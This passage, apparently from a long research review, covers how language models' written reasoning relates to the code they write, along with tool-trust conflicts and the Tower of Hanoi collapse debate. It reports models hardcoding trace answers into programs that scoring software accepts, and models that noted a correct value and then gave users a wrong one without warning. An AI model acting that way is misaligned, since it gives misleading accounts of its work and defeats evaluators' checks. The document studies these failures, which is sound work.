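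This behaviour was more common in Python than in the declarative languages. The difference was largest on visit planning, where the solver-like share of the trace was 20 percentage points higher in Python. A Python program for that task needs code to search through possible orders of visits, which is awkward to write, while a declarative solver finds the order itself. Most comparisons of prose with code use Python, so they are more exposed to the problem.

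### What the program takes from the trace

Most of this written reasoning was redundant, because all but 163 (9%) of the 1,791 programs that ran and printed something searched for the answer from scratch. Those 163 took at least part of the answer from the trace: 47 were hardcoded, 88 were partly fixed and 28 were steered.

Of the 47 hardcoded programs, 40 came from GPT-OSS on visit planning in Python. For one of them, the model worked out in its trace that a traveller should wait at Nob Hill until 10:58, travel for 17 minutes and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. The program only printed four sentences describing this itinerary.

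That program passed because the itinerary was valid. Scoring software checks only what a program prints, and a program that finds a valid itinerary by searching prints the same kind of text as one that has the itinerary written into it. All 26 hardcoded programs whose trace had the right answer passed, and all 19 whose trace had the wrong answer failed. Their accuracy is therefore the accuracy of the trace, even though it is recorded as the accuracy of code. When the trace's answer was right, programs of all four kinds were correct at least 93% of the time, so the scores don't show which programs did any of the computation.

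Inheritance, where a program repeats the model's own answer, makes the scores for prose and executed code closer than they would be if the two solutions were independent. It cannot explain the 31-point advantage of executed code in the three-route study, because repeating an answer can't make it more accurate.

Hardcoding can be far more common than in this study. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write programs for various hard reasoning tasks. On the tasks best suited to a program, more than half of its programs contained a hardcoded answer. One question was how many large objects in a picture were in front of one object and behind another. The program set two counters to zero, discussed what the picture showed in its comments, set the counters to 2 and 1, and printed 3. The right answer was 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash does not write a long trace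 first, so the comments were probably the only place it could reason. Chen and colleagues had seen the same behavior in 2022.

Stein and colleagues checked each program for faults, such as a hardcoded answer, and had the model try again if they found one. This cut the number of trivial programs by up to 76%. On the 1,138 problems where the method replaced a hardcoded answer, accuracy rose by only 5.2 points, compared with 20 points where it repaired a syntax error. A model can still set up the computation wrongly when it has to compute its answer instead of hardcoding it.

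### Warnings, batching and placeholders

Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways of stopping models from solving the problem in the trace.

The simplest intervention was a warning in the prompt. One version told the model not to work out the answer and then write code that just outputs it. The other told it not to substitute the given values into any arithmetic. Both included a worked example of good and bad behaviour, taken from word problems about wages to avoid giving hints about the real tasks. The warnings reduced the solver-like share of the trace from 20% to between 14% and 15% and did not change accuracy.

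Warnings worked best on the most blatant cases. On the visit-planning task, the number of hardcoded programs from GPT-OSS fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. The number of partly hardcoded programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. Some programs, particularly under the first warning, now did the timetable arithmetic but still visited friends in an order set in the trace, which is harder to spot than a printed itinerary.

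The second method was batching, in which the model gets five problems of the same type in one prompt and must write five programs. The idea is that a model can design the code once but would have to solve the problems in prose five times. Solver-like tokens per problem fell by 62%, but total reasoning tokens fell by almost the same proportion, so the solver-like share barely changed. Accuracy dropped by 5.9 points on average, and by 15 to 26 points on the logic-grid puzzles.

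The third method removes the values that the model would need to solve the problem. Take a prompt that asks for a 30-minute meeting between Judy and Nicole on Monday, between 9:00 and 17:00, when Nicole is busy from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 10:30 to 16:30. A model can hardly read this without noticing that 10:00 is free. With placeholders, the prompt looks like this:

> Schedule a meeting for Person1 and Person2 for D1 between T3 and T5 on Day1. Person1 is free all day. Person2 has meetings during T3 to T2 and T4 to T6.

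The numbers in the placeholder names are shuffled, so T2 may be later than T3. The model can tell that the meeting has to avoid both intervals, but not whether the gap between T2 and T4 is long enough. It has to write out the structure of the problem and leave the rest to the program. A simplified solution would be:

```
def minutes(name):
    hours, mins = VALUES[name].split(":")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(mins)

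busy = [("T3", "T2"), ("T4", "T6")]
length = VALUES["D1"]
for start in range(minutes("T3"), minutes("T5") - length + 1):
    end = start + length
    if all(end <= minutes(a) or start >= minutes(b) for a, b in busy):
        print(VALUES["Day1"], start, end)
        break
```

The program receives `VALUES`, a table in which T3 is "9:00", T2 is "10:00", D1 is 30 and so on, only when it runs. It then steps through the day minute by minute and prints "Monday 600 630", which is 10:00 to 10:30 in minutes after midnight. The model never had the values, so it could not have hardcoded this answer.

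Placeholders cut solver-like tokens by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78. On the same problems, the two warnings cut them by 32% and 18%. With placeholders, accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +5.9. The biggest gain was in GPT-OSS's visit planning in Python, which rose from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 problems there, and for 13 of these an earlier program had inherited something from the trace.

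The 97% may be an underestimate, because a human who checked ten paragraphs that Gemma had marked as solver-like in placeholder traces agreed about only four. However, the researchers tested placeholders on just two models and the two scheduling tasks, where the values are easy to separate from the structure. Separating them is much harder in a logic puzzle whose clues are the structure. Placeholders can also make traces longer. Qwen's grew by 54%, partly because they covered possible problems with the hidden values, such as a meeting that ends at midnight, although GPT-OSS's shrank by 31%.

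A comparison between prose and code can give the model the actual values for the prose solution and only placeholders for the program. The model then can't work out the answer in its trace and copy it into the program, so the two calculations are independent. Both solutions still depend on how the same model understood the question.

### Agreement as evidence

If two separate methods give the same answer, that answer seems more likely to be right. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) quantified this in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*. They started from self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times, often 40, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This takes a lot of computation, and the 40 attempts tend to resemble one another. Saparkhan and colleagues instead alternated between prose and executed programs, and stopped as soon as a prose answer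 and a program answer matched.

Across five models and five sets of mathematical problems, the first prose answer and the first program answer matched 78.6% of the time, so two attempts were enough in those cases. Stopping at the first match of any kind gave 85.4% accuracy with 4.3 attempts on average, compared with 84.6% for forty attempts in prose alone.

To decide when to stop, Saparkhan and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which updates the probability of a claim as evidence comes in. Suppose a program gives the answer y, and let C be the event that y is "safe", a term explained below. The model needs three numbers, which the researchers estimated from practice problems:

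- c, the probability that y is safe before any comparison
- a₁, the probability that a prose answer matches y
- a₂, the probability that y is safe, given that a prose answer matches it

From these it works out how often a match occurs when y is safe (q₁) and when it is not (q₀):

q₁ = a₁a₂ / c

q₀ = a₁(1 − a₂) / (1 − c)

If k of t prose answers match y, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | k, t) = c·q₁ᵏ(1 − q₁)ᵗ⁻ᵏ / [c·q₁ᵏ(1 − q₁)ᵗ⁻ᵏ + (1 − c)·q₀ᵏ(1 − q₀)ᵗ⁻ᵏ]

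For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the estimates were c = 0.862, a₁ = 0.667 and a₂ = 0.999. These give q₁ = 0.667 × 0.999 / 0.862 ≈ 0.773 and q₀ = 0.667 × 0.001 / 0.138 ≈ 0.005, so a safe answer gets a match about three times in four and an unsafe one about once in 200.

Now suppose the first prose answer does not match. The top of the fraction is 0.862 × 0.227 = 0.196. The other term is 0.138 × 0.995 = 0.137. The probability that y is safe is then 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.137), or about 0.59. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

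| Prose answers so far | Probability that the program's answer is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.862 |
| One, which matches | 0.999 |
| One, which does not match | 0.59 |
| Two, of which one matches | 0.996 |
| Two, neither of which matches | 0.25 |

A match is much stronger evidence than a mismatch. Safe answers don't get a match nearly a quarter of the time, usually because the other route went wrong, so a single mismatch doesn't settle whether an answer is safe. The method stops once the probability passes 0.975, and for GPT-4o one match is enough to reach that point, even after a mismatch.

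The 0.999 for a single match is a₂, which was a measured input to the model. The formula adds something only from the second comparison onwards, where it treats each prose answer as independent evidence. This is optimistic, because a language model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again.

### Why "safe" is weaker than "correct"

The table shows that 99.9% of matching answers are safe, not that 99.9% are correct. Saparkhan and colleagues call an answer safe if it is correct or if the full set of 40 attempts would also have produced a wrong answer. This definition is sensible for deciding when to stop making more attempts, because they wouldn't help in either case, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to believe the answer.

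In one of their examples, the task is to find the number of boys in the third of a school's three classes. Each class has 20 students, and half of all the students are girls. The first class has 15 girls and the second has 12, so the third has 3 girls and 17 boys. In its prose solution, GPT-3.5 calculated the 3 but gave it as the number of boys. Its program did the same subtraction and printed 3. The full set of attempts also gave 3, and this wrong answer is safe by the definition.

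A rough bound shows how many wrong matches the definition could miss. With the full 40 attempts, GPT-4o got 12.8% of the test problems wrong. If its prose and its program had agreed on a wrong answer to each of those problems, nearly a fifth of all matches would have been wrong (12.8 out of 66.7), and a₂ could still have been 0.999. The real share is surely lower, because hard problems tend to produce scattered answers, but it can't be worked out from a₂.

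The definition also explains why q₀ is so small. An unsafe answer is a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right, so it is normally a one-off error, and the same error rarely occurs in two different routes. A misunderstanding that affects both prose and code will usually affect all 40 attempts, and the result then counts as safe under the definition, so q₀ excludes most cases in which both routes fail.

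Those cases look different from ordinary slips. When only one route fails, the error tends to be typical of that form. Prose solutions contain arithmetic mistakes, such as "53 − 35 = 8". Programs do the arithmetic correctly but may express a relationship wrongly. For example, a program that calculates the wait for a bus that comes at regular intervals needs the remainder after dividing the elapsed time by the interval. If it uses Python's `/` operator instead of `%`, it gets a meaningless fraction.

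When the prose solution and the program were both wrong, Saparkhan and colleagues usually found the same misreading in both. In one problem, Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90 and makes $7.50 a year from it, and the model has to find the year in which he starts earning money. GPT-4o answered 12 in prose, and its program also printed 12 because it counted the years until the total reached $90. The arithmetic is correct in both, but after 12 years Carlos has only broken even, so the expected answer is 13.

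In a rarer case, more attempts would have helped. A company raises salaries every year by 10% of the initial salary for employees who have been there for five years. GPT-4o applied the rise only once, in prose and in code, and got $7,920 both times, while the full set of attempts produced the correct $9,360. (The paper's own explanation compounds the rises, which would actually give about $9,583.)

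There is still good evidence that a match between a prose answer and a program's answer is a better sign of correctness than a match between two answers of the same form. Accuracy was lower when the researchers stopped at the first match between two prose answers, or between two programs, than when they stopped at a match between prose and code. The errors in the two forms are partly separate. However, the benefit of comparing forms seems to depend on the strength of the model. With a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accepting the first match between any prose answer and any program answer gave 49.8% accuracy, against 51.4% for 40 attempts in prose.

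### Matching answers and matching methods

The study of solver-like behaviour by Amonkar and colleagues helps test whether agreement is evidence that an answer is correct, rather than safe. They found 84 cases in which the trace reached a wrong answer and the program then searched for the answer independently. The program printed the same wrong answer as the trace in 37 cases, found a correct answer in about 27, and went wrong in some other way in the remaining 20 or so.

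Some of the 37 may involve inheritance too subtle for Gemma to detect. In many of them, though, it is more likely that the model misunderstood a constraint, solved the problem in prose using that misunderstanding, and then wrote it into the program, so that even a thorough search would find the wrong answer.

Independent programs printed the trace's answer in 1,027 of the 1,174 cases that allowed a comparison. The trace's answer was wrong in 84 of the 1,174 cases (about 7%), but in only 37 of the 1,027 where the program matched it (just under 4%). Trusting only matching answers would have halved a reader's error rate, which is useful but far short of what 0.999 suggests. This rough estimate is also pessimistic, because the model had usually already solved the problem before it wrote the program.

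A mismatch needs care too. Many scheduling problems have several valid solutions, so the trace and the program can differ and both be right.

Even when the prose and the program both give the correct answer, they may have reached it in different ways, so checking whether the methods match requires comparing them directly. In *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning*, Lin, Pei and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1.3 million training examples, each with a program and a prose solution to the same problem. They first checked that the program's output matched the prose answer. A language model then judged whether the two solutions followed the same reasoning, and the researchers discarded any example that failed either test.

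They also saw the reverse of solver-like behaviour. When a model wrote a problem and its prose solution while looking at a correct program, the prose was often poor or wrong, perhaps because the model relied on the code. So they had the model write the problem from the program first, then solve it in prose without seeing the program.

A solution with a good plan can also fail because the code is missing a library import, and one with a flawed plan can pass the tests by luck. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the reasoning-implementation gap. Before using a solution to study the quality of reasoning, they therefore checked separately whether the plan was logically sound and whether the code did what the plan described. GPT-4o made the first assessment, and two of the researchers checked it by hand.

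The human check mattered because models often fail to tell sound plans from flawed ones. Fan and colleagues made 219 pairs, each with one sound and one flawed plan for the same programming problem. GPT-4-Turbo picked the sound plan 64% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Lin and colleagues used an automated check for an easier task, deciding whether two solutions take the same approach, but its results still warrant some caution.

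### When the prose and the program's output conflict

So far, someone else has compared the answers from the prose and the program, but in many systems the model compares them itself. It reasons in prose, runs code, receives the output and gives a final answer. If the output conflicts with its reasoning, it has to choose which to follow.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied small open models trained to run Python while solving mathematical problems. They used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output, and in more than half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. One question asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The program correctly returned 17, but the model had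 reached 18 in its written reasoning and gave that as its answer.

Cases like this, where the model overrode a correct output, made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and test that Xu and colleagues examined. Looking only at errors makes these cases seem more common than they are, because when the model accepted a correct output, its answer was usually right and so was not counted.

Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its code. They take the probability of the most likely token at each position in the program and combine these probabilities into a geometric mean, which a few very uncertain tokens can lower sharply. They then instruct the model to trust the output if the mean is high, or to reconsider both its reasoning and its code if the mean is low. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. It can't catch every error, since a model may misread the question and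 still write its program with complete confidence.

Other experiments found the opposite failure. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a Python interpreter, and secretly changed the numbers it returned. They multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also changed the sign of half of them. On average, the models gave the false number as their answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was nearly as high, 33.5%, on problems they could solve without the interpreter.

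The models differed widely in how often they accepted the interpreter's false output. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided, but accepted the false output on 60.2% of those it could solve. Muse Glimmer-30B, which was about equally good at the arithmetic, did so on 4.7%. The models were also much more likely to accept a false number from the interpreter than the same number from the user.

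These two studies used different models, tasks and sources of conflict, so their results do not contradict each other. Both fit the view that many models lack a reliable way to choose between conflicting sources. A comparison of prose with code should therefore record each answer before the model has access to the other. If the program's output is already available to the model, a matching answer in prose may just be copied.

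The final answer can also misrepresent what the model worked out. Yang and colleagues found traces in which the model questioned the interpreter's output and wrote down the correct value, then gave the user the wrong one, usually without a warning. Such a run looks like an arithmetic error if only the final answer is scored.

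## Telling a missing method from a failure to carry it out

The three-route study found that execution errors were common on average across many tasks. To tell them from formulation errors on one kind of problem, a researcher can set the same model four tasks:

1. Explain the method in words.
2. Write the method as a program, which an interpreter then runs.
3. Solve the problem by hand, writing out the steps without an interpreter.
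4. Solve it by hand again, with a correct algorithm in the prompt.

Giving a model an algorithm should help if the model lacks one and make little difference if it already has one, so the last two tasks are most useful as a pair.

| Explains it | Writes a working program | Solves by hand | Solves by hand with the algorithm | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The model has the method but can't carry it out at this size |
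| No | No | No | Yes | The method was missing, and the model can carry it out once it has it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The model knows the method but doesn't use it unprompted |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The method is hard to express as code, or the model codes badly |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | The model remembers the answer, or uses a method it can't describe |
| No | No | No | No | Unclear until the model tries a smaller problem |

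A model may reproduce a famous program from memory, so it also helps to change the problem's labels or rules. A model may also stop partway through a long answer without having made a mistake, and this should be counted separately from a wrong step. Almost any model fails once the answer is long enough, so the tests need to cover several problem sizes.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi suits these tests because its method is short and its solutions are long. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the smaller n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the goal, and then moves the others on top of it:

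```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
    print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 attempts per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude was almost always right with five disks. Models began to fail at about eight, and accuracy fell to nearly zero past a size that differed between models. Around that point the traces also got shorter, even though most were far below the 64,000-token limit.

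The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because working out a solution should take more computation than following one. But the result makes sense if the models already knew the method, which is a standard programming exercise. Their conclusion that models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" goes beyond what this experiment shows, which is that the models couldn't carry out a long procedure by hand, whether or not they were given it.

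### The reply

In a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) ran the missing program test by asking models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Together with the Apple results, this gives the pattern in the first row of the table.

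However, the reply is weak evidence. It gives no scores and states that it had too few trials for a proper statistical test. It describes its models as the ones Apple tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both lists. Lawsen had the idea and ran the experiments, and Claude Opus wrote most of the text. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen described the paper as "intended as obvious satire". The news site The Decoder reported that it was a joke filled with errors, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it on the same grounds.

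The most important error concerned the length of the answers. The first version assumed that a model writes out the full list of moves again at every step. The output would then grow with the square of the number of moves and pass 64,000 tokens after six or seven disks, which would neatly explain the collapse. In fact, the models wrote the list once. The revised version allows ten tokens per move, so an eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens and the limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before this. (The first version also announced five tokens per move and calculated with ten, and the revised one still gives the Apple paper the catalogue number of the DeepSeek-R1 report.)

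The revised reply argues instead that models choose to stop early. It quotes a model that wrote, in someone else's replication, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Scoring software that marks such an answer wrong does count unwillingness as inability, but one quotation doesn't establish how often this happened. Stopping early also can't explain attempts that contained an illegal move. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about 100 correct moves.

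The reply is right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues scored the models as failing when there were six or more pairs and the boat held three people, but these cases have no solution.

### Shorter prompts and newer models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the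 goal, which suggests they had lost the plan while still following the rules.

Once the researchers removed the impossible cases from River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. That puzzle takes far fewer moves but has very few valid solutions and no obvious pattern to follow, so failure there looks more like a missing method.

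Another way to deal with length is to leave out problems whose solutions wouldn't fit. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) capped the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks for models that can write 32,000 tokens. Across its 44 tasks, taking away tools still lowered accuracy by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

These Hanoi experiments all used models from 2025. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two stronger models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a different puzzle with a similar structure. In this puzzle, a hidden formula turns a string of bits into a 0 or a 1. The model gets the formula's first terms and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that out, and find which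 three input bits explain the rest. More known terms require more calculation, but the method stays the same.

| Known terms | Sol by hand | Sol with an interpreter | Opus by hand | Opus with an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

A random guess is right once in 220 tries, so both models end up close to chance when they work by hand. (Four more of Sol's runs with the interpreter ended in server errors.) Here too, the models could specify a calculation that they could not do themselves. Newer models have since replaced these two, and the length at which a model fails will have changed.

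An interpreter also lets a model see its program's output and fix mistakes, so some of the gain could come from that feedback. Koplow and colleagues checked this with two small Qwen models. After a model solved one step with the interpreter, they left its working program in the conversation, switched the interpreter off and gave it the next step. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, even with three chances to revise. This test resembles the fourth diagnostic task, except that the model had written the algorithm itself.

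Two other studies looked at what goes wrong during a long procedure. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini record the situation at each step, and compared their records with the true situation. In most failed runs, the record became wrong before the first invalid move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that, on problems of medium difficulty, stated the rules correctly and then broke them, or drifted from the position implied by their earlier steps. Both findings fit the idea that a model can retain the rules while losing track of the current position.

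### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before. It then gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 4% |

With ten disks, a model will usually fail if it gets one move in 1,000 wrong and usually succeed if it gets one in 10,000 wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply without the model losing an ability at some threshold. Occasional random errors can also explain why Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which Shojaee and colleagues found puzzling. If 1% of moves go wrong at random, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, but it will often come before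 move 50 or after move 200.

Still, Claude's accuracy falls more sharply as disks are added than it would if its slips were independent. A model that gets 99% of moves right would nearly always fail with eight disks, but it would also fail about a quarter of the time with five, where Claude hardly ever failed.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that produces a sharper fall. Each step of a repetitive task depends on only a few earlier tokens. The network's attention, which decides how much each earlier token counts, is slightly off and lets in a little of the irrelevant ones. These errors build up as the text gets longer. They also tend to push in the same direction, because the same imperfect weights process every token. When the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the accuracy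 a on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The number r measures the noise relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. The formula gives the chance that a random error in q dimensions stays within a fixed distance of zero.

For Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They gave the disks random labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and supplied a rule that requires no planning. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1, whose position gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the curve closely for all three models tested.

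The next table uses their best-fit values for Gemini 2.5 Pro (r = 0.000075 and q = 3). For comparison, it includes independent slips at a rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 100 moves. The figures in the table are calculated from the two formulas, not measured.

| Moves | Independent slips | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 127 (seven disks) | 68% | 52% |
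| 255 (eight disks) | 46% | 11% |
| 1,023 (ten disks) | 5% | 0.2% |

When errors accumulate, a model's accuracy stays nearly perfect for a long stretch and then falls rapidly, which is easy to mistake for a sudden loss of reasoning.

The formula fit the results well across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one written procedure, its results fit the formula. This supports their explanation, although the fitted value of q, which counts wrong tokens, was then 0.56, and a fractional count is hard to interpret.

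The evidence for the mechanism is also weaker than the evidence for the curve. The researchers fitted two numbers separately for each model and task and did not measure attention. The fit was equally good on average when they assumed that the errors were unrelated, and they preferred related errors mainly because the resulting values of q were easier to interpret. They did test one practical prediction, that labelling each digit with its place should help if irrelevant tokens cause the errors. A prompt that turned the numbers into polynomials, which label every digit in this way, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at multiplication above that of the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. But this prompt also changed the method, so the improvement may not be due to the labels alone.

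The stepwise Hanoi results are harder to reconcile with this account. If errors build up over a long text, starting a new prompt every few moves should nearly remove them, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at eight disks. One possible reason is that at each new prompt the model has to work out from the position alone how far through the plan it is. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues didn't run the same model on the whole puzzle in one go, so it is unclear how much the shorter prompts helped.

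### Whether explaining and executing are separate abilities

Another explanation is that a model learns to describe a procedure and to carry it out as two unconnected skills. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". In the paper's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explains the procedure correctly, using the same two numbers as an example and getting the comparison right.

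Zhang traces this to training. A model learns to predict the next token in textbooks that explain multiplication and in texts that contain finished multiplications, but nothing in that process makes it apply the explanations when it multiplies. In Zhang's view, the network also can't multiply exactly within a forward pass, so it stores patterns that give roughly the right result.

The direct evidence that stating a method is separate from carrying it out comes from LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. Zhang took 250 arithmetic problems and wrote each in three ways: as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), as an equation, and as a sentence about a worker making parts. In the model's internal representations, the instructions formed one cluster, and the equations and sentences lay closer to each other than to the instructions. But instructions also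 use different words from equations, so a model would probably separate them even if it used the same machinery for both. The equations also already contained their answers, so the model wasn't calculating anything. Tracing the circuit a model uses while it adds gives more direct evidence than comparing finished sentences. Zhang leaves reasoning models to future work.

The failure to benefit from a supplied algorithm might seem to favour separate abilities. However, accumulating errors predict the same result, because an algorithm doesn't make the individual steps more accurate. Other findings distinguish the two accounts better:

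- **Short problems.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves for five disks. If knowing a procedure had no connection with carrying it out, it is unclear why execution would work so well up to a certain length. Memorised solutions could explain this for the standard puzzle, but not for the version with random labels.
- **The effect of instructions.** A written procedure changed how Gemini 2.5 Pro added, and the polynomial prompt made Flash better at multiplying. Instructions can therefore guide execution, at least in these models.
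- **Single-step errors.** Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 takes hardly any steps, so errors have no time to accumulate. The mistake needs another explanation, and Zhang's suggestion that the model associates "9.11" with a date is a reasonable one.

Strict separation is therefore unlikely for the reasoning models in these experiments. But a good explanation of a method is still poor evidence that the model can apply it.

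### When the program is the weaker form

So far the program has been the more reliable test of whether a model has a method. This depends on the method being easy to write as a program, and many visual concepts are hard to write that way. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees six pictures that share a concept and six that lack it or show a contrasting one, and has to find the rule. The rule might be that the shapes are elongated in one set and compact in the other, or that a shape's narrow "neck" is horizontal in one set and vertical in the other.

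In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) gave models the correct rule and five labelled pictures from each side, and asked them to classify the remaining two. The models did this either by reasoning in prose or by writing programs. A program for "elongated" needs an exact cutoff, so an optimiser adjusted numbers like this to fit the labelled pictures.

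| Type of concept | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prose | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, programs | GPT-4o, prose | GPT-4o, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level concept | 90.4% | 85.8% | 86.7% | 77.3% |
| Number | 87.8% | 75.6% | 79.4% | 68.9% |
| Sameness | 84.5% | 89.3% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Size | 97.2% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 87.5% |
| Spatial relation | 74.4% | 79.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Langenfeld and colleagues conclude that prose is better for high-level concepts and programs are better for exact calculation. Both models did better with prose on high-level concepts, but only Claude did better with programs, and only on sameness and spatial relations. Claude did better with prose on size, the category that most obviously involves measurement, and on number, where a program often has to divide a picture into parts that are hard to define. GPT-4o did better with prose in every category, probably because it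 was worse at writing programs. Some of the gaps may also depend on just a few pictures.

The two forms complemented each other. When the researchers used programs that fitted the labelled pictures and prose otherwise, Claude's overall accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 83.5% for prose alone and 82.1% for programs alone.

In these results, the models had the rule in words and could often apply it to a picture, but couldn't always define it precisely enough for a computer. When the program failed, a researcher who looked only at the program would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the concept. This is the case in the fourth row of the table of four tasks.

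### Where the competence lies

A claim about what a model can do needs to specify the form of the answer, the size of the problem and the tools available. With 255 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol can solve the formula puzzle with an interpreter but not by hand. Which result matters depends on the use, so there is little point in calling one of them the model's real ability. Someone who wants the answer can provide an interpreter, but that may not be possible when the model is relied on to check a long procedure by reading it.

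The 2025 models seem to have had the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi and could follow it for dozens of moves, but not reliably for hundreds. This doesn't show whether they could have invented the method, since they had surely seen it in training. A better test would use a new puzzle with an equally short solution method, first at a size the model can manage and then at larger sizes.

The distinction also matters for reading a trace, because a model may explain the recursive method correctly and then depart from it by making an illegal move. Readers who skip the moves will miss the error, and those who notice it may wrongly conclude that the model never knew the method.

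## What the model can solve without writing anything down

Checking a trace line by line only makes sense if the model used it. Asking the model to answer directly, without writing any reasoning, helps show whether it did. If the model can solve a problem only with a trace, some of the work probably had to pass through the text. If it can also solve the problem directly, the trace may or may not record the work. On such problems, probes can sometimes detect the answer in the model's activations before the trace reaches it.

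### How many steps fit into one forward pass

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a Transformer, with its fixed number of layers, can compute when the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length, n.

| Written tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a shallow circuit can solve in parallel (a class called TC⁰) |
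| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Also problems that require following a simple machine from state to state |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

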